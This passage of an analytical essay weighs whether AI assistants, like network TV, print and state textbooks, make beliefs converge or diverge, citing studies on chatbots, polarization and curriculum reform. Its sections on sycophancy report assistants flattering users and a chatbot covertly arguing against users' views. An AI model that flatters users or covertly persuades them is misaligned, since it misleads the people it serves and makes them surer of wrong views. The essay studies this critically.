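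Lippmann's plan was also openly elitist. He wanted the public "in its place", so that everyone could live free of "the trampling and the roar of a bewildered herd". The philosopher John Dewey, whom The Nation (2025) calls Lippmann's great opponent, wanted the public to take part in working out what to do. Williams accepts much of this criticism. He writes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", that Lippmann was naive to trust experts to serve the public, and that language models might reduce the diversity of views in society.

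Williams and the heirs of Mill therefore agree on more than it seems, and much of their disagreement comes from comparing a shared source with different alternatives. Mill compared it with earnest argument between people who believed different things. Williams compares it with what people actually read and watch today, and expects assistants to be more reliable than most of that, even with their biases. Asking an assistant may leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have read three good books that contradict one another, but probably better off if they would otherwise have watched a stranger's video about vaccines.

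### The precedent of network television

American network television is the main historical evidence that a converging medium can work as Matthews describes. Three networks dominated dinnertime viewing in the 1960s and 1970s. With so few competitors, each network wanted the broadest possible audience and gained little by being different. Their newscasts relied overwhelmingly on official sources, such as politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important organisations. According to the historian Charles Ponce de Leon, whom Matthews quotes, this contributed to "the illusion that seemingly everybody of importance" held views within a narrow range.

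To find out whether television changed politics, Campante and Hojman (2010), in *Media and Polarization*, relied on its arrival in different parts of the United States at different times. Some of the delay had nothing to do with local politics, because the government stopped the building of stations during the Second World War and then froze new licences for several years from 1948. They followed about 2,900 counties from 1940 to 1967 and gave each county the ideological score of its member of the House of Representatives. Political scientists calculate these scores from votes in Congress, on a scale from roughly −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The main measure of polarization was the distance between a county's score and the average for all counties in the same year. This measures spread, because the distance stays the same if every county shifts left or right by the same amount.

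Each additional year of television reduced the distance by about 0.0056. Over twenty years that comes to 0.11, or about one standard deviation of the measure, which is a large effect. The estimate hardly changed when Campante and Hojman controlled for population, education and race.

Television could have reduced polarization in Congress in two ways. Watching similar programmes might have brought viewers' opinions closer together, and politicians would then have followed them toward the middle. Or television might have interested previous non-voters in politics. Such people tend to be moderate, so politicians would have courted them, and polarization would have fallen without anyone changing their opinions. In the published version, Campante and Hojman (2013) call these the ideology effect and the motivation effect.

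Turnout helps to separate the two. New voters raise turnout, while more similar opinions lower it because the candidates become more alike and people have less reason to vote. Campante and Hojman split the counties by family income and got the following results.

| Counties | Change in polarization per year of television | Change in turnout per year of television |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | −0.002 (not statistically significant) | +0.19 percentage points |
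| Middle third | −0.005 | −0.12 points (not statistically significant) |
| Richest third | −0.012 | −0.59 points |

Television seems to have brought new voters to the polls in the poorest counties, but polarization fell most in the richest ones, where turnout dropped. This pattern suggests that television reduced polarization mainly through its effect on ideology. That is still an inference from how politicians and voters behaved, since Campante and Hojman had no survey of what viewers believed. Their closest measure was the gap between the two parties' vote shares in each county, which narrowed by about a third of a percentage point per year of television. This result was weaker when they included counties split between several districts.

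American radio was local and varied in the 1920s, and some stations in Chicago catered to particular ethnic groups. It became uniform as national networks took over in the 1930s and 1940s. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), groups radio with television as a medium that gave elites and experts a monopoly, but that description doesn't fit radio's early years. Campante and Hojman found that places with more exposure to network stations had less polarization, but found no such relationship for independent stations. If that is right, a medium's effect depends on how many different programmes people can hear, and the same technology can make views diverge in one decade and converge in the next. However, the estimate for independent stations is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the networks', and Campante and Hojman don't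 claim that radio caused the difference.

They think the media mainly amplified changes that began elsewhere. Television can't have started the decline in House polarization, because polarization fell more in the two decades before the 1940s than in the two decades after.

None of this shows whether the views in the middle were any good, and Matthews calls what the networks produced "an inherently limited and slanted consensus". In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Smith could have said the same things without trouble. People now fondly remember Walter Cronkite's broadcast against the Vietnam War, but Matthews, following the critic Louis Menand, says such moments were rare. Network television is decent evidence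 that a shared source can narrow political differences, but poor evidence that people converge on knowledge.

### What chatbots say about politics

Burn-Murdoch tried to test the claim directly on assistants in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026). He started with tens of thousands of Americans' answers to the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey. According to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch had each chatbot discuss 61 topics from the survey, each several times, with simulated users that were also language models. Half of the simulated users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. He matched simulated users with chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

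All the chatbots Burn-Murdoch describes nudged the simulated users away from the most extreme positions. Grok moved conversations toward the centre-right, which pushed most users to the right but committed conservatives toward the centre. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved conversations toward the centre-left by similar amounts. Burn-Murdoch reports that even when the chatbots knew users' politics, they still moderated hardliners on both sides, on average. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism.

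That last result helps separate two explanations. Noah Smith, in Asia Times, expects moderation because models learn from text by people of all parties, so a Democrat who talks to one hears something like the average view of the country instead of that of their friends. Williams expects alignment with experts. Where a sizeable minority of the public believes something that almost no specialist does, an assistant reflecting the public would sound unsure, while one reflecting the specialists would not. On vaccines and autism, at least, the chatbots followed the specialists. But plenty of the survey's questions concern what the government ought to do, and many of those have no expert answer, so a shift to the centre on them can't be counted as a shift towards expert knowledge.

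Burn-Murdoch measured what chatbots say, but he assumed how that would affect what people believe. James Rosen-Birch attacked this assumption in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's final opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 percent) and the chatbot's response (20 percent).

Suppose two users start at 0 and 10 on a ten-point scale and a chatbot answers both with a 5. The formula moves each user a fifth of the way toward the answer, so they end at 1 and 9, whether or not a real person would have found the answer convincing. Even if a flattering chatbot answered the first user with a 2 and the second with an 8, they would end at 0.4 and 9.6. The users can move apart only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than their starting opinions. The analysis can therefore show that the chatbots' answers were less spread out than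 the users' opinions, but the formula itself produces the convergence of opinion.

By the same arithmetic, two moderates who both start at 5 end at 5.2 and 4.8 if one talks to a chatbot that answers 6 and the other talks to one that answers 4. Grok and its rivals could therefore bring the extremes closer together while separating moderates who used to agree.

Rosen-Birch also objects that the experiment cited for the 20 percent figure, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested models that researchers had told to persuade people, and doesn't support a universal shift of that size. He is right that deliberate persuasion differs from everyday use. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the models' most persuasive arguments in the same experiment tended to be the least accurate. This is a further problem for the optimists, because people haven't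 converged on knowledge if they converge because an assistant gave them a large number of dubious claims.

His complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is less fair, since half the simulated users had political personas and Burn-Murdoch says he accounted for it. Still, telling a chatbot someone's politics is a weaker test of sycophancy than having it talk with that person for months.

Burn-Murdoch seems not to have published a reply to UnHerd, but he discussed his data on Bluesky with another critic, who gives one side of the exchange in the From Arse to Elbow blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026). After the exchange, the blogger thought that the questions were chosen to bring out differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" of the scale was roughly where Barack Obama stood. If so, some of what looked like steering people away from extremism was a nudge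 away from fairly ordinary party positions. The blogger also observes that moderate and expert views can conflict, as they did when news organisations "balanced" climate scientists with sceptics.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, studied real people rather than simulated users. Two randomized trials with representative American samples found that conversations with AI reduced polarization over the Ukraine war and immigration policy. In the first trial, the reduction was 20 percentage points and lasted a month. But the AI was again used for persuasion, so the trials show only that a chatbot can reduce polarization when someone gives it that task.

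### Whether accuracy pays

Even if today's assistants mostly repeat expert opinion, their makers could change them. Williams doubts they will want to. He argues that these companies hope to earn huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence, and that partisan or false answers would make this harder and expose them to lawsuits and embarrassment. Vox points out that a social media platform that sells advertising can earn more from a video claiming the Earth is flat than from a lecture on astrophysics, whereas a law firm won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong.

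This protects the public's beliefs about politics or health only if models that are accurate at work are also accurate in conversations at home. Vox argues that they usually will be, because a company can't easily build irrationality into a model's politics without making it less useful elsewhere, as Musk apparently discovered. Yet Grok leaned further right than its rivals in Burn-Murdoch's analysis, so a modest slant seems compatible with a working product. Flattery seems compatible with one too, since a model can summarise a contract perfectly and then tell its user that he was right in an argument with his sister. Sycophancy is Matthews's main reason for doubting his own theory, though he suspects that the prospect of large payouts to people harmed by it will push companies to reduce it.

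The argument also assumes that AI companies will keep earning their money from people who want work done. Brady and Finkel (2026) object that a company that funds its chatbot through advertising has a strong incentive to make it flatter users. And the argument assumes that governments won't dictate what assistants say, though an authoritarian government could require every major assistant to repeat its account of events.

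Customers can also punish only the errors they notice. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist will learn of the mistake from the judge, but someone who asks whether a tariff raised prices will probably never find out that the answer was wrong. Errors that experts share are the hardest to notice, because anyone who checks the assistant's answer against a textbook will find the same mistake there. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make assistants match expert opinion, but much less reason to make them improve on it.

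## The view that references divide opinion or barely move it

Mill and Williams both expect a shared reference to make its users think more alike, though they disagree about whether such a reference does good. But access to a larger number of authoritative texts can give people more to argue about, as many historians think it did after the invention of printing. Or people may take from a reference only what fits their existing views, in which case it changes little. Both possibilities apply to assistants too, because an assistant that flatters its users could give each of them a different answer.

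### Print and the Reformation

Eisenstein's *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968) starts from the increase in the number of books. A hard-working copyist finished about two books a year, whereas an early printed edition usually had 200 to 1,000 copies. Scholars had once travelled to consult different books, and many had concentrated on writing commentary on a single text. Once they could afford a shelf of books at home, they began comparing them. In a later book, quoted by Matthews, Eisenstein wrote that "contradictions became more visible" and "divergent traditions more difficult to reconcile".

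In one of her examples, printers published second-century and twelfth-century maps that didn't match, and she thought the confusion encouraged people to sort out the differences. Sailors' hand-drawn charts were more accurate than either, but few people had seen them.

Eisenstein also distinguished between giving one reader many texts and having many people study the same text. Printing did both, and some homes had only Bibles and catechisms. But sharing a text didn't guarantee agreement. Martin Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli both appealed to scripture against the Church. When they met at Marburg in 1529, they agreed on almost everything but couldn't settle whether Christ had meant "this is my body" literally.

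In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2012) found that European cities with a press by 1500 were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560, and 11.0 points more likely by 1600, than cities without one. He found no clear difference for 1530. Printing may not have caused the religious split, since large or literate cities might have been quicker to take up both the press and Protestantism. The estimates allow for population, universities, bishops, and distance from Luther's Wittenberg and Zwingli's Zürich.

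Rubin suspected that these figures were too low because the Church was one of the printers' best customers, so presses often went to cities where it was strong and reformers faced the most resistance. He therefore estimated the effect using each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had built his press. Gutenberg's associates kept the recipe for metal type secret and carried the craft outward, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press. Assuming that distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through the presses, a press raised the chance that a city was Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The abstract of Rubin's published version (2014) gives only the 1600 estimate, as "at minimum 29 percentage points".

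Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, challenges the assumption. Luther's writings were printed in Basel, near the edge of the Holy Roman Empire, within about two months of his first protest in 1517. Among the 63 cities that printed Luther by 1530, those closer to Wittenberg didn't start earlier. Zhao also replaced Wittenberg with other cities in earlier researchers' calculations and got similar results, probably because neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons. Zhao extends the criticism to Mainz, which makes the 52-point figure doubtful. The estimates of around ten points don't depend on Mainz, but they could reflect differences between cities that Rubin couldn't measure, such as literacy before printing.

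Dittmar and Seabold (2015), in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, collected records of more than 108,000 books and pamphlets printed in German-speaking Europe and used a statistical model of language to score the religious ones on a scale from Catholic to Protestant. Each additional printing firm in a city just before the Reformation was associated with about 20 percent more Protestant content. A city's only printer was usually also its official printer and risked losing government orders, while newcomers had less reason to be careful.

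Lively cities might have attracted both printers and reformers, so Dittmar and Seabold also used the deaths of master printers, which came at random times and opened the market to competitors. The result held up. Competition mattered most in cities under a feudal lord, where people had the least political freedom. In Cologne, a few publishers dominated and controlled new ideas more tightly, according to CORDIS's *Printing money*, an EU account of Dittmar's research. So printing could keep opinion narrow or help split it, depending on how many publishers competed. This gives some support to those who worry about two companies holding most of the market for AI assistants.

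Neither study measured what people believed. Rubin recorded each city's religion, and Dittmar and Seabold recorded what printers produced. When a city became Protestant, its inhabitants may simply have shifted together, even as Europe as a whole became more divided.

The historian Adrian Johns makes a more basic objection in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He denies that early print reliably produced identical texts. According to an article on History News Network, his main target is Eisenstein, and one of his examples is the pirated editions of *Hamlet*. In the first printed version, from 1603, the famous speech begins "To be, or not to be, I there's the point". Johns thinks the press alone couldn't make a book reliable, and that people in the trade had to find ways to vouch for it.

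Eisenstein had conceded that early editions were full of variants, but she thought even their mistakes showed what was new about print. A scribe's slip spoiled one copy, whereas the printers who left "not" out of the commandment against adultery in 1631 put the same error into a great many Bibles. Printers could also publish a correction that told scattered readers exactly where to look. Rubin answers Johns differently, arguing that what mattered for the Reformation was how fast printers could make copies, since even a badly printed pamphlet could turn someone against the Pope.

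If Johns is right, early print wasn't yet a dominant reference, because readers had good reason not to trust it by default. The Reformation would then be better evidence of what happens when many cheap rival sources arrive at once, as they did with the web, than of what happens when everyone consults the same encyclopedia.

### Taking only what fits

People can keep a reference from changing their opinions by not opening it, by looking up only questions on which they expect a welcome answer, or by demanding better evidence from passages they dislike. They often have a reason to do this, since being wrong about the effects of a tariff rarely hurts them, but disagreeing with their friends about it might.

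In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that executions deterred murder and the other suggesting that they didn't. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing. Afterwards each said its views had become stronger, so people could read the same material and end up further apart.

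The first part of that result has held up better than the second, which relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) ran larger experiments, including one on the death penalty, and compared people who saw the evidence with randomly chosen people who didn't. They found no backlash, and people on both sides tended to move a little in the direction of the evidence.

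Political scientists have been finding small effects of this sort since the 1940s. For *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet interviewed a panel of 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month during the 1940 presidential campaign. Newspapers and radio mostly reinforced what people already intended to do, and the campaign converted only about 8 percent of the panel to the other side. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues worked with Facebook around the 2020 election to cut the content that some 23,000 consenting users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The change made no measurable difference to how extreme or polarized the users' attitudes were. In an eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views and moved their opinions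 by only about one percentage point.

These studies mostly concern politics, where many adults already have opinions and loyalties. People usually consult a reference work about something on which they have no settled view, such as the cause of a rash or the date of a treaty, so it meets much less resistance. Changing one part of what people read for three months also can't show how the same source affects them over thirty years. If a source has shaped everyone in a country since childhood, researchers have nobody to compare them with.

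### Assistants that agree with their users

When this view is applied to assistants, the problem is sycophancy. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, accept that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories. But the researchers who found this had designed their chatbots to challenge people with evidence, and a company that depends on advertising has reason to build ones that agree with users instead. Brady and Finkel cite Facebook as a precedent. In 2009, it replaced its chronological feed with one sorted by popularity. On their account, the company wanted to keep people on the site, and divisive posts did that, though nobody there set out to divide Americans.

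OpenAI started showing ads to ChatGPT's free users by February 2026. Within six weeks, according to Brady and Finkel, it was earning more than $100 million a year from over 600 advertisers. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel think this promise doesn't address the danger, which is that designers gradually favour whatever keeps people talking, and people seldom return to an assistant that contradicts them.

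Subscriptions create some of the same pressure, since an annoyed customer can cancel. But assistants can learn to flatter without either, because of how companies train them. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices and scores new answers, and the company adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Suppose people judge 100 pairs of equally accurate answers, where only one answer in each pair agrees with the user, and they choose that answer 55 times. The scoring network learns to give agreement a small bonus. An assistant trained to score as high as possible may then agree far more than 55 percent of the time, because the bonus alone determines which answer scores higher.

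Training AI assistants on people's ratings does seem to encourage them to agree with users or flatter them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined people's choices between pairs of answers and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer they preferred. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users so heavily. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

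In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, an early attempt to measure sycophancy on political questions, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average the chatbots agreed 3.02 times as often as they disagreed, with a range from 1.63 to 6.22. The models are long out of date (the best known was GPT-3.5), and the opinions were unbalanced, with 199 in favour of the position in question and 134 against. A chatbot that firmly favoured all four positions and never flattered anyone would therefore agree about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed, which is close to the lowest score. A better test would have users with opposite views ask the same thing.

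*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them about politics, and a short conversation with one left them more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased. These experiments are the best support for Brady and Finkel, but the researchers set up the chatbots to agree or disagree, so they don't measure how much ordinary assistants flatter people. In Burn-Murdoch's 2026 simulations, ordinary chatbots nudged partisans toward the centre even after learning their politics.

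The rule for convergence given earlier can also show how far flattery weakens convergence. Suppose the reference's position *r* is no longer the same for everyone, because the assistant moves a fraction *s* of the way from its default position *d* to the user's own belief *x*:

*r* = (1 − *s*)*d* + *sx*

The rule then multiplies the spread of beliefs by 1 − *w*(1 − *s*), where *w* is the fraction of the way that users move toward the answer. If *w* is 0.2, an assistant that ignores users' opinions (*s* = 0) shrinks the spread by 20 percent. One that moves its answer halfway toward each user's opinion (*s* = 0.5) shrinks it by 10 percent, and one that repeats their opinions (*s* = 1) leaves it unchanged.

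In this calculation, as in Burn-Murdoch's formula, users move apart only if the assistant's answers are more extreme than their own opinions. But both calculations assume that hearing your own opinion repeated has no effect on you, and the experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest otherwise. An assistant that agrees with someone can also give them arguments they hadn't thought of.

Matthews replies that most people's answers won't differ much. A programmer who runs twenty AI agents, each with its own file of instructions, can make a model behave quite unlike everyone else's, but very few people do this. Most questions come with little context, whereas a social media feed is personalized from the start. He suspects that the conversations in which a chatbot supports someone's delusions involve a minority of users and long histories, though he says he isn't sure.

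This reply is strongest for a short question in a new chat. It becomes weaker as assistants collect context automatically, as ChatGPT has been able to do from users' past conversations since 2025. Even in a new chat, the wording of a question can reveal what the user believes, as when someone asks why a tax cut failed.

### Where the three views part

The disagreements between the three views come down to five questions.

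| Question | References narrow belief | References spread knowledge | References divide people or barely move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do references change beliefs at all? | Yes, partly through what they leave out | Yes, mostly by passing on what experts know | Little where people already have loyalties, more where a text gives them something new to dispute |
| Do they shrink the spread of beliefs? | Yes | Yes, by drawing people toward expert opinion | Often not, and they may widen it |
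| Do assistants resemble one another? | Yes, because companies train them on similar text in similar ways | Yes, because customers pay for accuracy | By default perhaps, but less once they adapt to each user |
| Does agreement harm judgment? | Often, because people lose their critics | Less than the present fragmentation does | The greater danger is that people grow surer of opposing views |
| Do shared errors get corrected? | Slowly, if nobody is left to notice them | Usually, when experts notice and customers complain | It depends on whether rivals are free to publish and readers want to hear them |

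People who hold the third view don't all agree. If readers took from a text only what they already believed, print couldn't have turned Catholics into Protestants, and a flattering chatbot would have little effect on their beliefs. References can both divide opinion and barely move it only if they do so in different situations. For example, they might move people a long way on a new question but hardly at all on one where people have already taken sides.

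## What changes of textbook did to pupils' beliefs

Textbook reforms are the nearest thing to a controlled test of these views, because pupils don't choose their books. But governments tend to rewrite textbooks when other things are changing too, such as who holds power or relations with neighbouring countries. If pupils' opinions shift after a reform, the cause could be the new textbook or these other changes.

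Researchers can separate a new textbook's effect from other differences between year groups when the book reaches different places in different years, a pattern economists call a staggered rollout. Suppose one province gives the new book to pupils who start high school in 2008, while its neighbour waits until 2009. In the first province, average trust in the government on a five-point scale is 3.0 among pupils who started in 2007 and 3.3 among those who started in 2008. In the neighbour, where both groups used the old book, the averages are 3.2 and 3.3. Trust rose by 0.3 points where the book changed and by 0.1 where it didn't, so the book's estimated effect is 0.2 points.

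A lasting difference between the provinces can't produce that result, because the calculation uses only the change within each one. A national change of mood can't either, because it would have raised trust in both. An event could mislead researchers if it affected the first province's 2008 entrants much more than its 2007 entrants, but most local events, such as an earthquake or a corruption scandal, affect pupils a year apart in much the same way.

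### China's politics textbooks

In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this method to study a reform that reached every Chinese province except Shanghai between 2004 and 2010. Pupils one year apart studied different politics textbooks for three years, and each group's college entrance exam was based on its own books. The government openly intended the kind of moulding that Mill feared from state education. In 2001 the Ministry of Education wrote that schools should form "a correct worldview" in students, and the chair of the committee that rewrote the politics books expected them to "influence an entire generation of young people".

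The new textbooks used the word "election" 120 times, up from twice in the old ones, and "market economy" 67 times, down from 208. A new passage contrasted orderly political participation, which takes place under the Communist Party's leadership, with disorderly participation.

In spring 2013, nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University answered an online survey about their political views. They came from 29 provinces and had started high school between 2006 and 2009. About 94 percent picked out the cover of the textbook that Cantoni and colleagues expected them to have used. In the table, a plus sign means opinion moved the way the government wanted. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one shown if the textbooks had no effect, so a small p-value is evidence of an effect.

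| Topic | What the government wanted | Estimated effect of the new books | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, courts, army and police | More trust | +0.25 standard deviations | 0.006 |
| Bribery and officials' motives | A better opinion of officials | +0.16 standard deviations | 0.015 |
| Democracy in China | A belief that China is democratic | +0.21 standard deviations | 0.004 |
| Unrestricted democracy | More caution | +0.16 standard deviations | 0.067 |
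| Free markets | More scepticism | +8.7 percentage points | 0.034 |
| Ethnic identity | A sense that the Han majority and the minorities are one people | +0.06 standard deviations | 0.40 |
| National identity | Feeling Chinese more than a world citizen | +0.05 on a five-point scale | 0.51 |
| Environment | More concern | −0.16 standard deviations | 0.10 |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would take a student from the middle of the old-book group to about its 60th percentile. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the new books hadn't made students more trusting overall.

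The evidence for these effects is good but not overwhelming. When Cantoni and colleagues allowed for students from the same province resembling one another across years, the p-value for trust rose from 0.006 to 0.062. They also assigned the reform dates to provinces at random 10,000 times, and only about 2 percent of these random assignments produced a stronger result for trust than the real one. Fewer than one in five undergraduates had answered the survey, so the team later visited the dormitories and got 347 of the others to complete it on paper. The estimate for trust was similar, but too imprecise to add much.

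The reform failed on the environment and had no clear effect on identity. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw protecting the environment as a threat to economic growth, and that the books didn't say much about it anyway. Space can't be the whole explanation, though. A phrase for the Chinese people as a single ethnic group went from one mention to 100, and ethnic identity hardly moved. (That estimate is also imprecise, and the true effect could be as large as the one on opinions about bribery.)

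Evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students who had used the new books were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have bought shares, which fits their greater doubts about markets. They were about as likely as other students to vote, join the Party or work with classmates from ethnic minorities. But students had few chances to act on their political views, and Beijing's most recent local election took place before the youngest of them arrived. Cantoni and colleagues therefore used a survey of older adults, in which people who trusted local officials were less likely to protest or refuse to pay taxes. They calculate that the new books might make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to do these things. This estimate holds only if trust itself makes people less likely to protest, and if the link between the two is the same among students as among older adults.

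The new textbooks affected students who regularly read foreign news sites about as much as they affected other students, though the two groups differed in some of their opinions. This result bears directly on whether rival sources protect people from a dominant one.

### Did the students become more alike?

Cantoni and colleagues tested whether the new textbooks moved students' beliefs in the same direction, not whether they made those beliefs more alike. But an appendix gives the standard deviations of students' answers to six questions about trust in parts of the state, and all six are lower among students who used the new books. The drop averages about 6 percent, and is smallest for the courts (0.75 to 0.74) and largest for the police (0.86 to 0.75).

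This is weak evidence of convergence. The figures compare students of different ages from different provinces, without the corrections that make the main results credible. The scale also stops at 5, so when trust rises, students already at 5 can't move up with everyone else, and the answers bunch together.

With the new textbooks, the share of students who gave local government 1 or 2 out of 5 fell from 23 to 16 percent, and the share who gave it 4 rose by about 9 percentage points. (Cantoni and colleagues put the rise at nearly 12 points, but their percentages for the old books add up to only 97.) Students with the new books still used the whole scale, and fewer than 60 percent of them gave the same answer to any of the six questions.

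Even a careful test of the spread of students' beliefs would have left the main question open, because students with the old books had shared a compulsory text too. The study compares one dominant reference with another, so it can only show how a change of content affected beliefs. To measure the effect of sharing a book, researchers would need a comparison group whose schools had each chosen a different one.

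### Taiwan's new history

Unlike China's reform, a reform in Taiwan had a clear effect on national identity. For decades, Taiwanese textbooks had treated the island as a minor part of Chinese history and used "our country" sometimes for China and sometimes for Taiwan. In September 1997, junior high schools introduced a series called *Knowing Taiwan*, which gave Taiwan's history 116 pages instead of 16 and covered it separately from China's.

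All of Taiwan changed textbooks at once, so *Curriculum and National Identity* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 2022) compares pupils by birth date instead of by region. Children born in August 1984 started school a year earlier than those born in September 1984, and so just missed the new books. Both groups grew up with the same elections and the same crises with China, so any sudden jump in opinion between them is probably due to the books.

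Chen and colleagues used national surveys from 2003 to 2005 to study people born within two years of the cutoff, who were 18 to 23 when surveyed. Among those who had used the old books, 61 percent called themselves Taiwanese rather than Chinese or both. The new books raised this by about 18 percentage points. The estimate falls to 13 points without people born from March to May 1984, whose answers were unusual. Chen and colleagues also tried 384 false cutoff dates, and only four gave a bigger jump than the real one.

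When a question has two possible answers, a shift in the same direction across a group also changes how often its members agree. If 61 percent of a group call themselves Taiwanese, two people picked at random give the same answer about 52 percent of the time (0.61² + 0.39²). At 79 percent, they do so about 67 percent of the time. The new books made young people's answers more alike, but only because most of them already called themselves Taiwanese. A rise from 30 to 48 percent would have made them agree less often.

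The effect seems to have depended on how hard pupils studied the textbooks. It was about 31 points among those who went on to academic high schools or universities, who had probably studied harder, and close to zero among those who took the vocational route. It was also larger in towns where fewer people thought of themselves as Taiwanese, which would tend to make those towns more like the rest of the island in how people identified.

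Calling oneself Taiwanese had limited political consequences. The new books didn't measurably increase support for independence or for the parties that favour it. They did raise the share of people who strongly agreed that Taiwan should declare independence if this wouldn't lead to war, by about 13 percentage points from a base of 13 percent. Chen and colleagues think the threat of war explains the difference.

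By ages 24 to 33, those who had used the old books were about as likely to call themselves Taiwanese as those who had used the new ones. Taiwanese identity was spreading anyway, from 17 percent of the population in 1992 to 60 percent in 2015, so the new books seem to have brought forward a change that most of their readers would have made later.

A second reform, of Taiwan's senior high schools in 2006, also separated Taiwan's history from China's. But Hong and Lyu (2024) found in *Not Always a Panacea* that it made pupils more likely to report both a stronger Taiwanese identity and a stronger Chinese one. The new lessons had made them curious, and they looked up more about both cultures. This is the opposite of the narrowing mechanism described earlier, in which readers stop looking elsewhere.

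### Evolution in American schools

American states set standards for what public schools should teach in science, and they have long disagreed about evolution. In *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, Arold (2022) used a score for how fully each state's standards covered evolution, from 0 (no coverage or a creationist slant) to 1 (very thorough coverage). Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states raised their score and 15 lowered it, in different years. Arold argues that the exact year of each change depended largely on the election calendar and on when state education board members' terms ended.

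Going from 0 to 1 on this scale raised the share of evolution questions that pupils answered correctly at the end of high school by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 32 percent. In a separate national survey of about 1,800 adults, it raised the share who believed that humans developed from earlier animals by 33 points, from an average of 58 percent. It also made people about 23 percent more likely to work in the life sciences, which is only 0.035 percentage points because such jobs are rare. Arold kept all three findings in the version published in 2024.

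The p-value of the 33-point estimate suggests that the true effect could plausibly lie between about 12 and 55 points. The estimate also compares the two ends of the scale, whereas most pupils were already somewhere in between. Arold calculates that if every state adopted the most thorough standards, belief in evolution would rise by a fifth, which would take it from 58 to about 70 percent.

Arold also deals with a flaw that economists have found in many studies of staggered rollouts. Once a state has reformed, the usual calculation can go on using it as a comparison for states that reform later. If the first state's beliefs are still changing because of its own reform, the comparison gives the wrong answer. Arold repeated the analysis without such comparisons. States that cut back on evolution still showed clear falls in knowledge and belief, but in states that expanded it the gains were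 small and could have been due to chance, until Arold left out people at the extremes of the scale. The evidence that removing evolution lowers belief is therefore firmer than the evidence that adding it raises belief. (This flaw probably matters less in the Chinese study, where the first pupils to use the new books and those who came later gave similar answers.)

The standards had no detectable effect on belief in God, churchgoing, party loyalty or opinions on subjects such as same-sex marriage. They had a large effect on belief in evolution among people raised as mainline Protestants, who tend to hold moderate views on the subject. The effect was smaller among people raised as Evangelicals, who mostly reject evolution, and among people raised without a religion, who mostly accept it already. Arold suggests that consensus on evolution could make society less polarized, but on these figures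 better teaching would have moved mainline Protestants closer to the non-religious and further from Evangelicals.

### Which beliefs moved

All three studies report a "persuasion rate", the share of people who changed their minds out of those who would otherwise have held a different view. In Taiwan, the share of people calling themselves Taiwanese rose by 18 points, out of the 39 percent who didn't already do so, which gives a rate of 46 percent. The rate was 47 percent for trust in local government in the Chinese study and 79 percent for belief in evolution in the American one, while a study of Fox News found 3 to 8 percent. Textbooks look more persuasive than television by this measure, but it exaggerates the effect when few people are left to persuade. The highest rate in the Chinese study, about 50 percent, is for not buying bonds, but the share of people not buying them rose by only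 2.6 percentage points because almost nobody was buying them to begin with.

Pupils' beliefs changed most on questions they hadn't already made up their minds about, such as whether officials are honest or whether humans descend from other animals. This fits the suggestion that reference works have the most influence on questions where people haven't yet taken sides. The Taiwanese result fits less well, since national identity is a very personal belief. Perhaps it changed because the old textbooks had left many pupils unsure what "our country" meant.

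Chinese pupils' views on the environment and American pupils' religious beliefs stayed the same for different reasons. Chinese officials tried to use the textbooks to make pupils care more about the environment and failed, whereas the American science standards weren't meant to change anyone's religion. The American result is good evidence that pupils can accept a textbook's account of one subject without changing their other beliefs, but it doesn't show that religious belief could withstand a textbook written to attack it.

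### The Short Course and private disagreement

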